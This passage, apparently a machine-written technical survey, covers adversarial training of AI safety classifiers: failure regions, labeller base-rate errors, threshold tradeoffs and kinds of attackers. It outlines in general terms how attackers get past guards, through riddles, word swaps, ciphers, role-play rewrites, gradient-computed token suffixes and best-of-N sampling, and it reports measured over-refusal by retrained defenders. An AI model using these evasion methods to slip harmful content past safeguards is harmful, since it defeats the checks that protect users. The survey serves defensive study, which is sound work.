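# Finding and shrinking the failure regions of safety classifiers by adversarial training

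## Safety classifiers and the attack-and-retrain loop

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail, is a model that reads the inputs or outputs of an AI system and decides whether they are harmful. In a chatbot, it runs alongside the main model. If a user asks for help making a chemical weapon, the classifier reads the request or the first lines of the reply, and the system stops before the user gets an answer. Adversarial training is one way to make such a classifier harder to fool. Someone attacks it, collects the harmful cases it missed, retrains it on them, and repeats the process.

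The classifier gives each case $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, higher when harm looks more likely, and the system blocks $x$ when the score reaches a threshold $t$. A miss is a harmful case that scores below $t$, and over-blocking occurs when a harmless case scores $t$ or higher. Raising the threshold reduces over-blocking but increases misses. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports this tradeoff for one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorting emails. A more cautious calibration cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

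Operators fix over-blocking first because nearly all their traffic is harmless. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers for Claude, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38%, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, which was enough to count against deployment. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic. To keep false positives this low, operators need graded scores that let them set a strict threshold. One guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With false positives held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches.

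### The failure region

Once the threshold is set, some harmful cases score below it. Let $A$ be the admissible inputs, meaning those the classifier must handle correctly, including strange ones that nobody would write except to defeat it. Let $h(x)=1$ when $x$ is harmful by whatever rule the developers have agreed on. The failure region is

$$F = \{x \in A : h(x) = 1 \text{ and } s(x) < t\}.$$

The failure region $F$ depends on the threshold $t$, the rule and the choice of $A$, as well as the trained model. Setting $t$ to zero empties $F$ because the system then blocks everything. A claim to have shrunk the failure region therefore means little unless over-blocking has stayed about the same.

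What counts as one case also matters. Anthropic's earlier system classified replies without the request as input, and attackers got past it by having the chatbot answer in riddles or substitute words that looked innocent alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced part of that system with a classifier that takes the reply and the request together as input, so the $x$ in the definition becomes a whole exchange.

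### Three senses of "shrinking"

The claim that training has shrunk $F$ may mean that the failure rate $P(F)$, the probability that a case drawn from ordinary use lands in $F$, has dropped. It may instead mean that an attacker needs more tries to find a failure. If the attacker draws tries independently from some distribution $q$, each try succeeds with probability $q(F)$, and the expected number of tries to the first success is $1/q(F)$. The strongest meaning is that $F$ is empty.

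Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day and its classifier misses 100 harmful ones, 99 in plain English and one in a rare language. An attacker who writes only in the rare language succeeds once in every fifty tries. The developers could retrain on the English misses and fix them all, or they could work on the rare language and remove 90% of the failures there.

| | Failure rate $P(F)$ | Search cost $1/q(F)$ | $F$ empty? |
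|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 in a million | 50 tries | No |
| English misses fixed | 1 in a million | 50 tries | No |
| Nine-tenths of rare-language misses fixed | 99.1 in a million | 500 tries | No |

Fixing the English misses makes ordinary use a hundred times safer but doesn't slow this attacker. If most of the rare-language misses are fixed instead, the attacker has to search ten times longer, but the daily number of failures barely changes. The expected number of tries also depends on both the classifier and the attacker. If the attacker switches to another language in which one try in twenty succeeds, that number falls to 20 even though $F$ is unchanged. If $F$ were empty, $P(F)$ would be zero and no choice of $q$ over admissible inputs would succeed.

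The gap between failure rate and search cost can be very wide in real systems. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured it on simulated humanoid robots trained to stay upright. From ordinary starting poses the median agent took about 110,000 episodes to fall once. An adversary that had learned, from earlier and clumsier versions of the agent, which poses were likely to end in a fall needed 33. The robot is a controller and not a classifier, but the arithmetic carries over. A test of 10,000 ordinary episodes on that agent would have come back clean about nine times in ten. (How many clean samples it takes to bound a failure rate is the business of a later section.)

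A low failure rate can also mislead because errors may lie close to most inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) compares the size of a classifier's error set with the average distance from a data point to the nearest error, for data on a high-dimensional sphere. Among error sets of a given size, the one with the greatest average distance is a cap, the piece of the sphere beyond a flat cut. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap holding 1% of the surface begins only about a tenth of a radius above the equator, so a typical point has an error nearby even though the classifier is correct on 99% of points. An attacker can then reach an error by making small changes to an ordinary input. Text may not behave like points on a sphere, but the example shows that a small $F$ can still be close to typical inputs.

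Cunningham and colleagues report how much effort attackers spent searching for failures in Anthropic's deployed system. Paid attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Neither this result nor the 0.05% refusal rate is an estimate of $P(F)$, and they state that no defence is perfectly robust.

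### One round of the loop

A round begins with the attacker, who may be a person or a program, searching for cases that look harmful and that the current classifier accepts. A labeller then checks whether each case is actually harmful. If a case is odd but harmless, the classifier was right to accept it, and training on it as harmful teaches the classifier to over-block. The cases that the labeller confirms as harmful are members of $F$.

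The learner adds the examples the attacker found to the training data, along with data from earlier rounds and harmless examples, and retrains the classifier. Retraining shifts the classifier's scores, so the threshold usually needs to be reset. The attacker then attacks the new classifier.

The attacker supplies a finite list, perhaps a thousand cases, but $F$ may contain more sentences than anyone could write down. If the classifier only memorised the list, it would correct those thousand cases and leave almost all of $F$ unchanged. A round of retraining therefore helps only to the extent that the classifier generalises from the listed cases to similar ones. Retraining can also make scores worse on other inputs, so the new failure region may include sentences that were not in the old one.

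### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest as a single optimisation problem, for image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ is an example and its correct label drawn from the data distribution $D$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model is badly wrong. The set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. For images, $S$ usually limits the change in each pixel's value to a small fixed amount, so the picture still shows the same thing.

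For the inner maximum, the attacker holds the model fixed and finds the permitted change to each example that produces the highest loss. The learner solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

Under the standard cross-entropy loss used to train a safety classifier, a harmful input $x$ has loss $-\log s(x)$, and the classifier misses it exactly when that loss exceeds $-\log t$. $F$ is therefore empty if the largest loss over all harmful admissible inputs is at most $-\log t$.

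The objective as written guarantees less than that, because it averages over examples drawn from $D$ and looks for the worst case only in the neighbourhood of each. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this average the adversarial risk and point out that it is a lower bound on the true worst-case risk. Usually no one can compute the inner maximum either. The worst case a real attacker finds is only a lower bound on it, and both gaps make a classifier look safer than it is.

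### From image classifiers to human attackers

Adversarial training first proved practical on images of handwritten digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an attack computed from the model's own gradients in little more than one extra pass through the network, which was fast enough to regenerate the attacks against the current model throughout training. Error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on ordinary images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Control networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, so almost all of the benefit came from searching for damaging changes rather than from adding variety to the training images.

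Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with a stronger one that takes many gradient steps. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were still more than 89% accurate on the digits, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

Goodfellow and colleagues could give an altered image of a digit the same label as the original, because slightly changing the pixels doesn't change the digit. Safety classifiers for text can't always reuse labels this way, because changing one word can turn a threat into a joke, and the altered sentence then needs a new label.

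In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for applying adversarial training to far more capable systems. When a single failure could do quick and irreversible damage, he reasoned, good average performance is not enough. The system must never fail too badly, even with small probability or on inputs unlike its training data. He proposed training an adversary to look for inputs that cause catastrophe, then using what it finds to train the system further. If the adversary finds none, one hopes that none exist. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* later took up the proposal for cases where rewarding acceptable behaviour as part of ordinary performance might not guarantee it.

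Christiano acknowledged that adversarial training may miss failures that take too long to find. Suppose the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The twentieth then takes about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, but a deployed system could encounter the thirtieth within a week because the world is much larger than any training set-up. He hoped to address this by making the adversary's job easier and by using an overseer clever enough to recognise a catastrophic output when shown one.

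An early objection on the same point was that the adversary has to find every way the system could fail, whereas just one is enough to cause a catastrophe in deployment. The objector accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but doubted that anyone could *know* it had, and so have a strong argument that no failures remained.

The objection seems right when applied to the claim that $F$ is empty, because a search can miss failures that exist. It has much less force against the more modest aims. A filter that forces an attacker to make 50,000 tries instead of 50 is worth having, even if everyone agrees that failures remain. But Christiano cared most about failures in which a capable system uses its intelligence against the people running it, and making those failures harder to find offers little reassurance.

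A year later, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to something close to a modern safety classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, they trained a detector of offensive messages on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to fool it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), who built a classifier that screens stories for injuries, name this work as the closest forerunner of their own in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

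Workers scored a point by writing a message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They had two tries per point and needed five points to win. Workers therefore both wrote the attacks and labelled them. After every thousand successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far, mixing in nine safe messages for each offensive one. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. In the fourth round, the messages were replies in a conversation. The last column of the table below is one divided by the share of messages that got through.

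| Round | Latest classifier | Average score (of 5) | Messages that got through | Tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 2.56 | 31.1% | 3.2 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 1.6 | 18.3% | 5.5 |
| 4 (conversation) | Retrained three times | 2.89 | 76.8% | 1.3 |

Over three rounds, the effort needed to find a successful attack rose about fourfold. Workers switched from swearing to negation, figures of speech and remarks that readers need some knowledge of the world to recognize as offensive. As a control, Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of offensive messages written with no classifier to beat. They compared the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are truly offensive) with recall. On the third round's attacks, the best control classifier scored 17.1, against 59.9 for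 the classifier trained on all three rounds of attacks. As with the digits, extra data alone did not produce the improvement that searching for failures did.

Adversarial training lowered F1 on ordinary data, the original Wikipedia test set, from 83.3 to 78.0. The drop came from precision, as 29% of the comments the final classifier flagged were harmless, up from 15%. Recall rose, with misses falling from 18.5% to 13.9% of offensive comments. Some of the gain in catching offensive messages may therefore come from the classifier flagging all messages more readily.

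In the fourth round, failures became easier to find again, and the earlier gains mostly vanished. The two measures for that round are inconsistent, since a 76.8% success rate with two tries per point should give a score near 4.7, but the score was 2.89. That score implies about 2.9 tries per success, which is still roughly half as many as in round three. The classifier had been retrained once more, and it had not become worse at single messages in any way that would explain the drop. The drop came from a change in $A$, which now included messages that are harmful only in the context of a conversation. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to someone asking whether to hurt themselves, and workers could not write such an attack in the first three rounds because those rounds used isolated messages.

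## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before anyone searches for failures, the developers have to define the failure region $F$ by choosing the admissible inputs, the rule for labelling harm, and the threshold. If they choose carelessly, the attacker can exploit flaws in the definition as well as the classifier's mistakes.

### Which inputs to admit

The narrowest option is to count only mistakes on small edits of real inputs, such as misspellings and swapped synonyms. Developers can then usually reuse the original input's label, as with the images of digits, so a program can produce and label thousands of attacks without anyone reading them. Ziegler and colleagues observe that most earlier work on language models either assumed the original label still applied or had another automatic source of correct labels. But real attackers don't limit themselves to small edits. A classifier that catches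 every misspelling of a request for a weapon may still miss the same request written as a scene from a play.

Developers can use a wider definition that includes any text a user might plausibly write, such as paraphrases, role play and excuses. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) includes attacks in which a program rewrites phishing requests as requests for employee-awareness training material. People could well send such messages, so fixing these misses protects real users. But the rewritten request doesn't automatically keep the original's label, because companies do run phishing training. It is also hard to decide what counts as plausible text.

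Ziegler and colleagues let any text count as a potential failure because they wanted to avoid every feasible failure. As a result, people had to label every example.

The choice of $A$ can determine whether a classifier looks reliable. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) attacked a classifier that decides whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Readable additions, such as a friendly preamble, got 3.4% of harmful replies past it. Adding 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) computed from the classifier's weights got 21 of 30 past it. This classifier therefore has a small failure region if $A$ contains only plausible text and a large one if $A$ allows any text. The computed additions matter most when attackers can obtain the weights, as they can for any openly released model.

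In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's team built test attacks from ciphers, translations and known tricks, then dropped every attack that failed to draw a harmful reply from a model without safeguards. The classifier doesn't need to catch a coded request that the chatbot can't decode, because that request does no damage. With this filter, $A$ grows as chatbots improve, since a stronger model may understand a code that an older one couldn't.

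### Who labels, and what happens to doubtful cases

A labeller needs a written rule. Anthropic uses a list of permitted and restricted content, called a constitution. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. The list of permitted content is essential for limiting over-blocking because it supplies harmless training examples close to the harmful ones.

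The rule must also specify whether useless help counts as harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies from 1 to 5 for willingness to comply and treated 3 or more as harmful, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count. Anthropic's grader instead compared each reply with the details in an unguarded model's answers. A confident but wrong recipe for a poison could therefore be a failure under Schwinn's rule but not under Anthropic's.

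Labellers disagree even with a good rule. Ziegler and colleagues let their labellers answer "Unsure" and trained the classifier to treat those cases as injurious. When two labellers disagreed about a case in the test data, a third broke the tie. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the "Unsure" option was missing for the ordinary test set, so the training and test labels followed slightly different rules.

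Another approach is to give uncertain cases their own label. The Qwen Team's guard model, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find the controversial cases, the team split its training data in half and trained models on one half with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models stricter than others. The team then ran these models on the other half and labeled the examples they disagreed on as controversial. Operators can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

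The mode greatly affects the score because public test sets follow conflicting rules. The largest version of the guard scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test set, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set. The headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. With either mode held fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the best rival guard's 87.0. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) objects that operators must accept or reject the whole controversial class, and offers an adjustable threshold instead.

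### Where to put the threshold

Ziegler and colleagues could use a very strict threshold because their system could write another story continuation whenever the classifier blocked one. Their final classifier blocked any continuation that scored above 0.18%. It missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations and blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

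A chatbot user whose question is blocked has no substitute for the answer. The prototype Anthropic opened to outside attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. For the next version, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on over-blocking, such as a maximum increase of half a percentage point in false positives on a public set of multi-turn conversations.

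The attacker should also search against the threshold the finished system will use. Ziegler's contractors could submit a case once its score fell below 5%. A case scoring 1% counted as a success, although the finished filter would block it. Such cases may still be useful for training, but counting them as failures overstates the size of $F$.

### How attackers exploit the rules

An attacker gets credit for an example when the classifier gives it a low score and the labeller labels it harmful. Often the easiest way to do this is to find a borderline example, where the low score is nearly right.

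Some of these cases are borderline. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested five guard models on attacked versions of examples that all five had originally blocked. The attacks succeeded much less often in high-severity categories than in low-severity ones, so an attacker who keeps every successful example will end up with mostly mild ones. Ziegler's contractors also drifted towards borderline injuries.

In other cases the harmful intent has disappeared. The most serious reports in Anthropic's programme relied mainly on two tricks, which both exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Some attackers softened the question, for example by asking how to extract a protein instead of a toxin. Others got the model to give very long replies, which scored points on the grading rubric because of their length. Even on a model with no safety training, only about 16% of a sample of the attack prompts succeeded,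 probably because the attackers had changed what the questions meant. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded, and the fair baseline for comparison is 16% rather than 100%.

Attackers can also benefit unintentionally from labelling mistakes. The best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the reply that an automated judge rates most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag about 100 in 10,000 tries even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues found that best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after they corrected for the judge's false alarms.

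### Why most confirmed failures can be false

Suppose an attacker submits 100,000 cases and 0.1% of them, or 100, are real failures. The labeller confirms 99% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. That gives 99 true confirmations and 999 false ones, so only 99 of 1,098 confirmed failures, about 9%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of submissions is real, and the labeller confirms a share $r$ of real failures and a share $f$ of the others, the real share of the confirmed cases is

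$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The labeller's results get worse as the classifier gets better, even when the labeller's own error rates stay the same.

| Real failures among 100,000 submissions | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Share of confirmed cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

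A mediocre labeller does little harm in the first round, when failures are plentiful, but several rounds later it may be filling the training set with mislabelled examples.

An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for the automated judges that researchers use. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, compared four of them with human labels on 100 replies. Gao compared another set with human majority votes on 596 replies. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked a judge on 270 replies and agreed with it on 86.7%. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, but that is a share of all 270 replies. As a share of the harmless replies, it is about 13%. In the table, the rates for Gao's judges are derived in the same way from their precision and recall, and the last column applies the formula with 0.1% real failures.

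| Judge | Harmless replies called harmful | Harmful replies missed | Share of confirmed cases that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 2% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 16% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted (Gao) | 13% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted (Gao) | 1% | 83% | 1.9% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% | 0.7% |

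The one judge in the table with a false-alarm rate near 1% achieves it by missing most of the harm. Some of these rates are rough because Eiras and colleagues had only 50 harmless replies, and Gao used small models with untuned instructions. Still, a labeller would need to be about ten times better than most of these judges to reach even the 9% in the example.

Small changes to a reply can also change how often a classifier misses harm. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the replies as stories, human labels did not change, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%. Putting harmless text before and after each reply made WildGuard miss every harmful one. In *MultiBreak* (2026), attack success on the same two chatbots differed by about 30% between two recent judges.

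### What retraining on false failures does

Training on the 1,098 confirmed cases can make the classifier block harmless questions. If a classifier can't tell the members of a group apart, it minimises its cross-entropy loss on them by giving each one a score equal to the fraction of the group labelled harmful. Suppose all 999 false failures among the confirmed cases are questions about extracting protein from beans, and the training data also contain 9,000 similar questions correctly labelled harmless. The best score for the whole group is then 999/9,999, or about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier now blocks every question about bean protein.

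The operators respond to the complaints by raising the threshold to 0.11. Questions about beans get through again, but so does every truly harmful case that scores between 0.05 and 0.11. The round has enlarged the part of $F$ it was supposed to shrink. Strict thresholds make this worse. At the 0.18% that Ziegler and colleagues used, two wrong labels in a thousand would be enough to block the group. A real classifier can tell many of these questions apart and may memorise some of the wrong labels, so the damage is usually less clear-cut than in this example.

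Something similar may have happened in the automated loop that Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran in *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*. Their defender is a chatbot that reads images and text and learns to refuse harmful requests itself, without a separate classifier. A second model, the attacker, writes questions to go with the images. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, judges the defender's replies, and the attacker earns a reward of 1 for each reply marked unsafe, provided the attack is in the required format. Attacks that succeed in at least half of repeated tries are added to the defender's training data as questions to refuse, and an equal number of harmless questions are added too. If Llama-Guard-3 repeatedly flags harmless replies to a question, the defender therefore learns to refuse a question it was right to answer.

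Over three rounds, the defender became much better at resisting two sets of attacks, JailBreakV-28k and MM-SafetyBench, and rarely refused harmless questions from a general knowledge test. Dai and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Attack success, JailBreakV-28k | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 19.2% | 67.3% | 0.0% |
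| Full method | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Without monitoring of refusals | 0.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| Without monitoring of attacker samples | 9.1% | 37.4% | 10.3% |

Removing the monitoring of refusals made the defender more cautious, but it kept its protection. Removing the monitoring of attacker samples made the defender refuse more harmless questions and also let more attacks through. More caution alone would have reduced successful attacks, so the defender had learned to refuse the wrong things.

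Dai and colleagues blame the ruined training on repetitive, low-quality attacks that still earned high rewards. Their monitoring measures only how much the attacks differ from one another, stopping training when diversity falls by 10%, and doesn't check whether the attacks are harmful. The experiment shows that a faulty attacker can ruin the training, but it can't separate the effect of false failures from the effect of repetition.

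### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to check that each attack keeps the harmful intent of the original request. *CHASE* (2026) uses a separate model for this check. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies the attacker's prompt score by a faithfulness score, so a prompt that drifts from the harmful objective scores close to zero. *Verifying Intent and Harm* rewrites an invalid attack once and drops it if it fails again. These checks reduce drift, but the checker also makes mistakes, and an attacker trained against it will tend to find them. Intent can also be ambiguous, as with the phishing request presented as staff training.

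Anthropic's later tests put more weight on the outcome. A reply counted as a failure only if it was not a refusal, covered at least a quarter of the topics in answers from an unguarded model, included at least two harmful topics, and answered the original question. These criteria would exclude many of the softened questions from the earlier programme, although a language model still does the grading.

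A second labeller helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example above, a second labeller with the same error rates would keep 98 of the 99 real failures and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, raising the share of real failures from 9% to 91%. If it repeated half of the first labeller's mistakes, the share would rise only to 16%.

Automated judges seem to share their mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues gave four judges replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the four were acting as second labellers checking the first. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, they did only slightly better than chance. For three of the four, when all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was right only 17% to 30% of the time. The first judge's own error rate is unclear because the paper's counts of harmful and harmless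 replies contradict the percentages beside them. These results are a strong reason to use a person as the second labeller, at least for a sample. But in Gao's audit, a polite refusal at the start of a harmful reply twice misled a human annotator, just as it had misled the judges.

Graded scores let developers reward clear-cut harm over borderline cases. *Learning to Attack and Defend* scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful objective ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and gives the attacker

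$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

A reply that scores 10, 9 and 9 gets 0.9, while a vague, mildly harmful one that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets 0.2. But a reply that scores 10, 0 and 10 gets 0.5 despite containing nothing harmful, because the formula adds harm and detail. Multiplying harm by detail would give that reply 0.

Grades are also least reliable in the middle of the scale. *ReasoningShield* (2025) uses three levels, and its classifier is less accurate on the middle one, "potentially harmful", than on the other two. Developers who reward only the top grade avoid these doubtful labels, but they don't search for failures on milder harms, where *Poly-Guard* found guards easier to fool. It seems better to train on the clear cases and send the doubtful ones back to whoever wrote the rule.

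Any remedy still requires measuring the labeller's errors on the current round's attacks. Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the labeller's precision. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 on data where about 45% of replies were harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.006, so a precision taken from an old benchmark can be far too high for a late round, when few replies are harmful.

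The correction also doesn't recover real failures that the judge rejects. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator reread 618 replies, most of them chosen because the automated grader had been inconsistent or had given no verdict. The annotator found 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels. The grader had caught only 69% of those 494. In a training loop, the other 31% would never have reached the learner.

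## Searching for inputs the classifier gets wrong

Even a good labeller helps only once an attacker has found cases worth labelling. An attacker that draws its tries from a distribution $q$ needs $1/q(F)$ tries on average to hit the failure region $F$. Each kind of attacker tries to reduce this number by shifting $q$ towards $F$, and how far it can shift $q$ depends largely on what information it has about the classifier.

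| Attacker | Information used | What it optimises | Main cost | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from ordinary use | None | Nothing | Labelling many harmless cases | Rare failures and inputs only an adversary would write |
| Unaided people | Verdicts and their own knowledge | Harmful text that gets through | Hours of work | Languages and tricks they don't know |
| People helped by software | Also scores, or the words that matter most | The same | Building the tool, then fewer hours | Ideas the tool doesn't support |
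| Gradient optimisation | The classifier's weights | A low score | Computing time | Failures that need a complete rewrite |
| Search on scores or verdicts | The answer to each query | A low score, or acceptance | Queries | Failures far from the starting text |
| Language model prompted to rewrite | Results of earlier tries, if the prompt includes them | Whatever the prompt asks for | Cents per try | Ideas the model rarely produces |
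| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | A reward for each try | Average reward | Training | Everything except its few favourite tricks |

### Random samples and human attackers

Suppose a classifier misses 100 harmful exchanges in every million. A labeller reading randomly chosen exchanges must read 10,000 on average to find one of these, which takes 83 hours at 30 seconds each. But random sampling doesn't require guessing where the failures are, and it finds them in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary use.

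People need far fewer tries to fool a weak classifier, such as the first one Dinan's crowdworkers faced, but a strong one can take them well over a thousand hours, as it did Anthropic's paid attackers.

Software can do some of the work that is slow for people, such as finding which words the classifier reacts to. Ziegler and colleagues gave their contractors a rewriting tool for this purpose. A person using such a tool still supplies the idea and judges whether the result is harmful, but may start to favour the edits that the tool makes easy.

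People and programs are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that entrants in open competitions range from highly skilled to inexperienced, and that some flood the system with repeated submissions, so the average success rate understates what a good attacker can do. Programs also make far more attempts, so a program with a lower success rate may still find failures faster. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities. Cost per distinct, confirmed failure is a better measure, as long as the labelling rule and the target are the same for every attacker.

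### Verdicts, scores and gradients

Suppose that to get a harmful request past the classifier, an attacker must replace five words, each with the right choice from 20 candidates. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "accepted" can't tell when four of the five are right, and may have to try all $20^5$, or 3.2 million, combinations. If the attacker sees the classifier's scores, and each right choice lowers the score by itself, testing the candidates one at a time takes 100 queries. An attacker with the weights can estimate the effect of all 100 replacements at once from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in each part of the input.

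Word replacements in real text interact, so a search that changes one word at a time can get stuck where only a combination of changes would help. Gradients only roughly estimate the effect of swapping a word, because a swap is not a small change, so attackers usually check the most promising swaps by querying the classifier. Misleading gradients can also make a weak classifier look strong. An attacker who sees only the classifier's verdicts can start from text that already gets through, and so would rarely search blindly.

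A low score does not show that the text is still harmful. Gao's computed additions avoided this problem because they left the harmful reply intact, but they were strings no ordinary user would type. A classifier retrained on them may learn to recognise strange strings and still miss a harmful request written as a play.

### Language models as attackers

A language model can write that play, changing the whole setting of a request in one step, which would be hard to do by searching over single words. It can then read the result and try again.

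The attempts are cheap. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a run against six chatbots that cost \$2.80 in total, or 6.7 cents per attack. About two-thirds of the money went on the chatbots under attack. Successful attacks took a median of two turns. These figures come from what the paper calls its ceiling case, and harder targets would cost more per success. If only one attack in 100 succeeded at the same price, each failure found would cost \$6.70 before labelling. Token use also varies between methods. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, *OpenRT* (2026) found that the lightest methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total, while the middle group used 1.6 to 3.3 million.

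A prompted model can use the results of earlier attempts only if they are in its prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. This training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the attacker can produce failures with little compute until the classifier changes.

Such an attacker can maximise its average reward by repeating one trick that works, so Dai and colleagues stopped training when the diversity of attacks fell. At the start of training, if one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, nearly every batch earns zero reward and the attacker has nothing to learn from. If the classifier gives graded scores, developers can avoid this by rewarding lower scores as well as successes. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues faced the same lack of signal but had no graded scores to use.

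### A learned failure predictor

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* tested simulated agents, a racing car and the humanoid robot described earlier, rather than text classifiers. Each test ran the agent from a starting condition $x$, which was a track shape for the car and a pose for the robot, and recorded whether it failed. Because the agent and its surroundings could behave randomly, each start had a failure probability $f_*(x)$. Running an episode is slow, so Uesato and colleagues trained a second model, $f$, to estimate this probability quickly, and used it to decide which starts to test.

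If $f_*$ were known exactly, the best strategy for finding one failure would be to repeatedly test the start $x_*$ where $f_*$ is highest until the agent fails. The paper states this as a proposition and leaves the proof to the reader, but it is short. Let $M = f_*(x_*)$. Every test, from any start, fails with probability at most $M$, so every strategy needs at least $1/M$ tests on average, and repeating $x_*$ needs exactly that many.

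With only an estimate $f$ of the failure probability, they had two reasons not to test its maximum in the same way. The maximum may be hard to find, and the true failure probability there may be low, because a high value of $f$ may just be an error. The searcher could then repeat that one start forever without finding a failure.

They used a simpler search instead:

1. Draw $n$ starts at random from the ordinary distribution.
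2. Run the agent from the one with the highest $f$.
3. If it doesn't fail, draw $n$ new starts and repeat.

They set $n$ to 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the robot. Fresh draws partly protect the search against errors in $f$, and every test is still a situation the agent could meet in ordinary use.

### Training the predictor on weaker agents

Training $f$ on the finished agent would have required too many episodes. The agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a dataset of about 300,000 episodes, as long as the robot's entire training, would contain about three falls. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where learning to score rare failures from ordinary runs is itself a rare-event problem.

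Uesato and colleagues took their examples from the training log, because earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. They trained $f$ to predict whether a logged episode ended in failure, given the episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. They left out episodes from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.

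A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability of version $\theta$ of the agent is

$$f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

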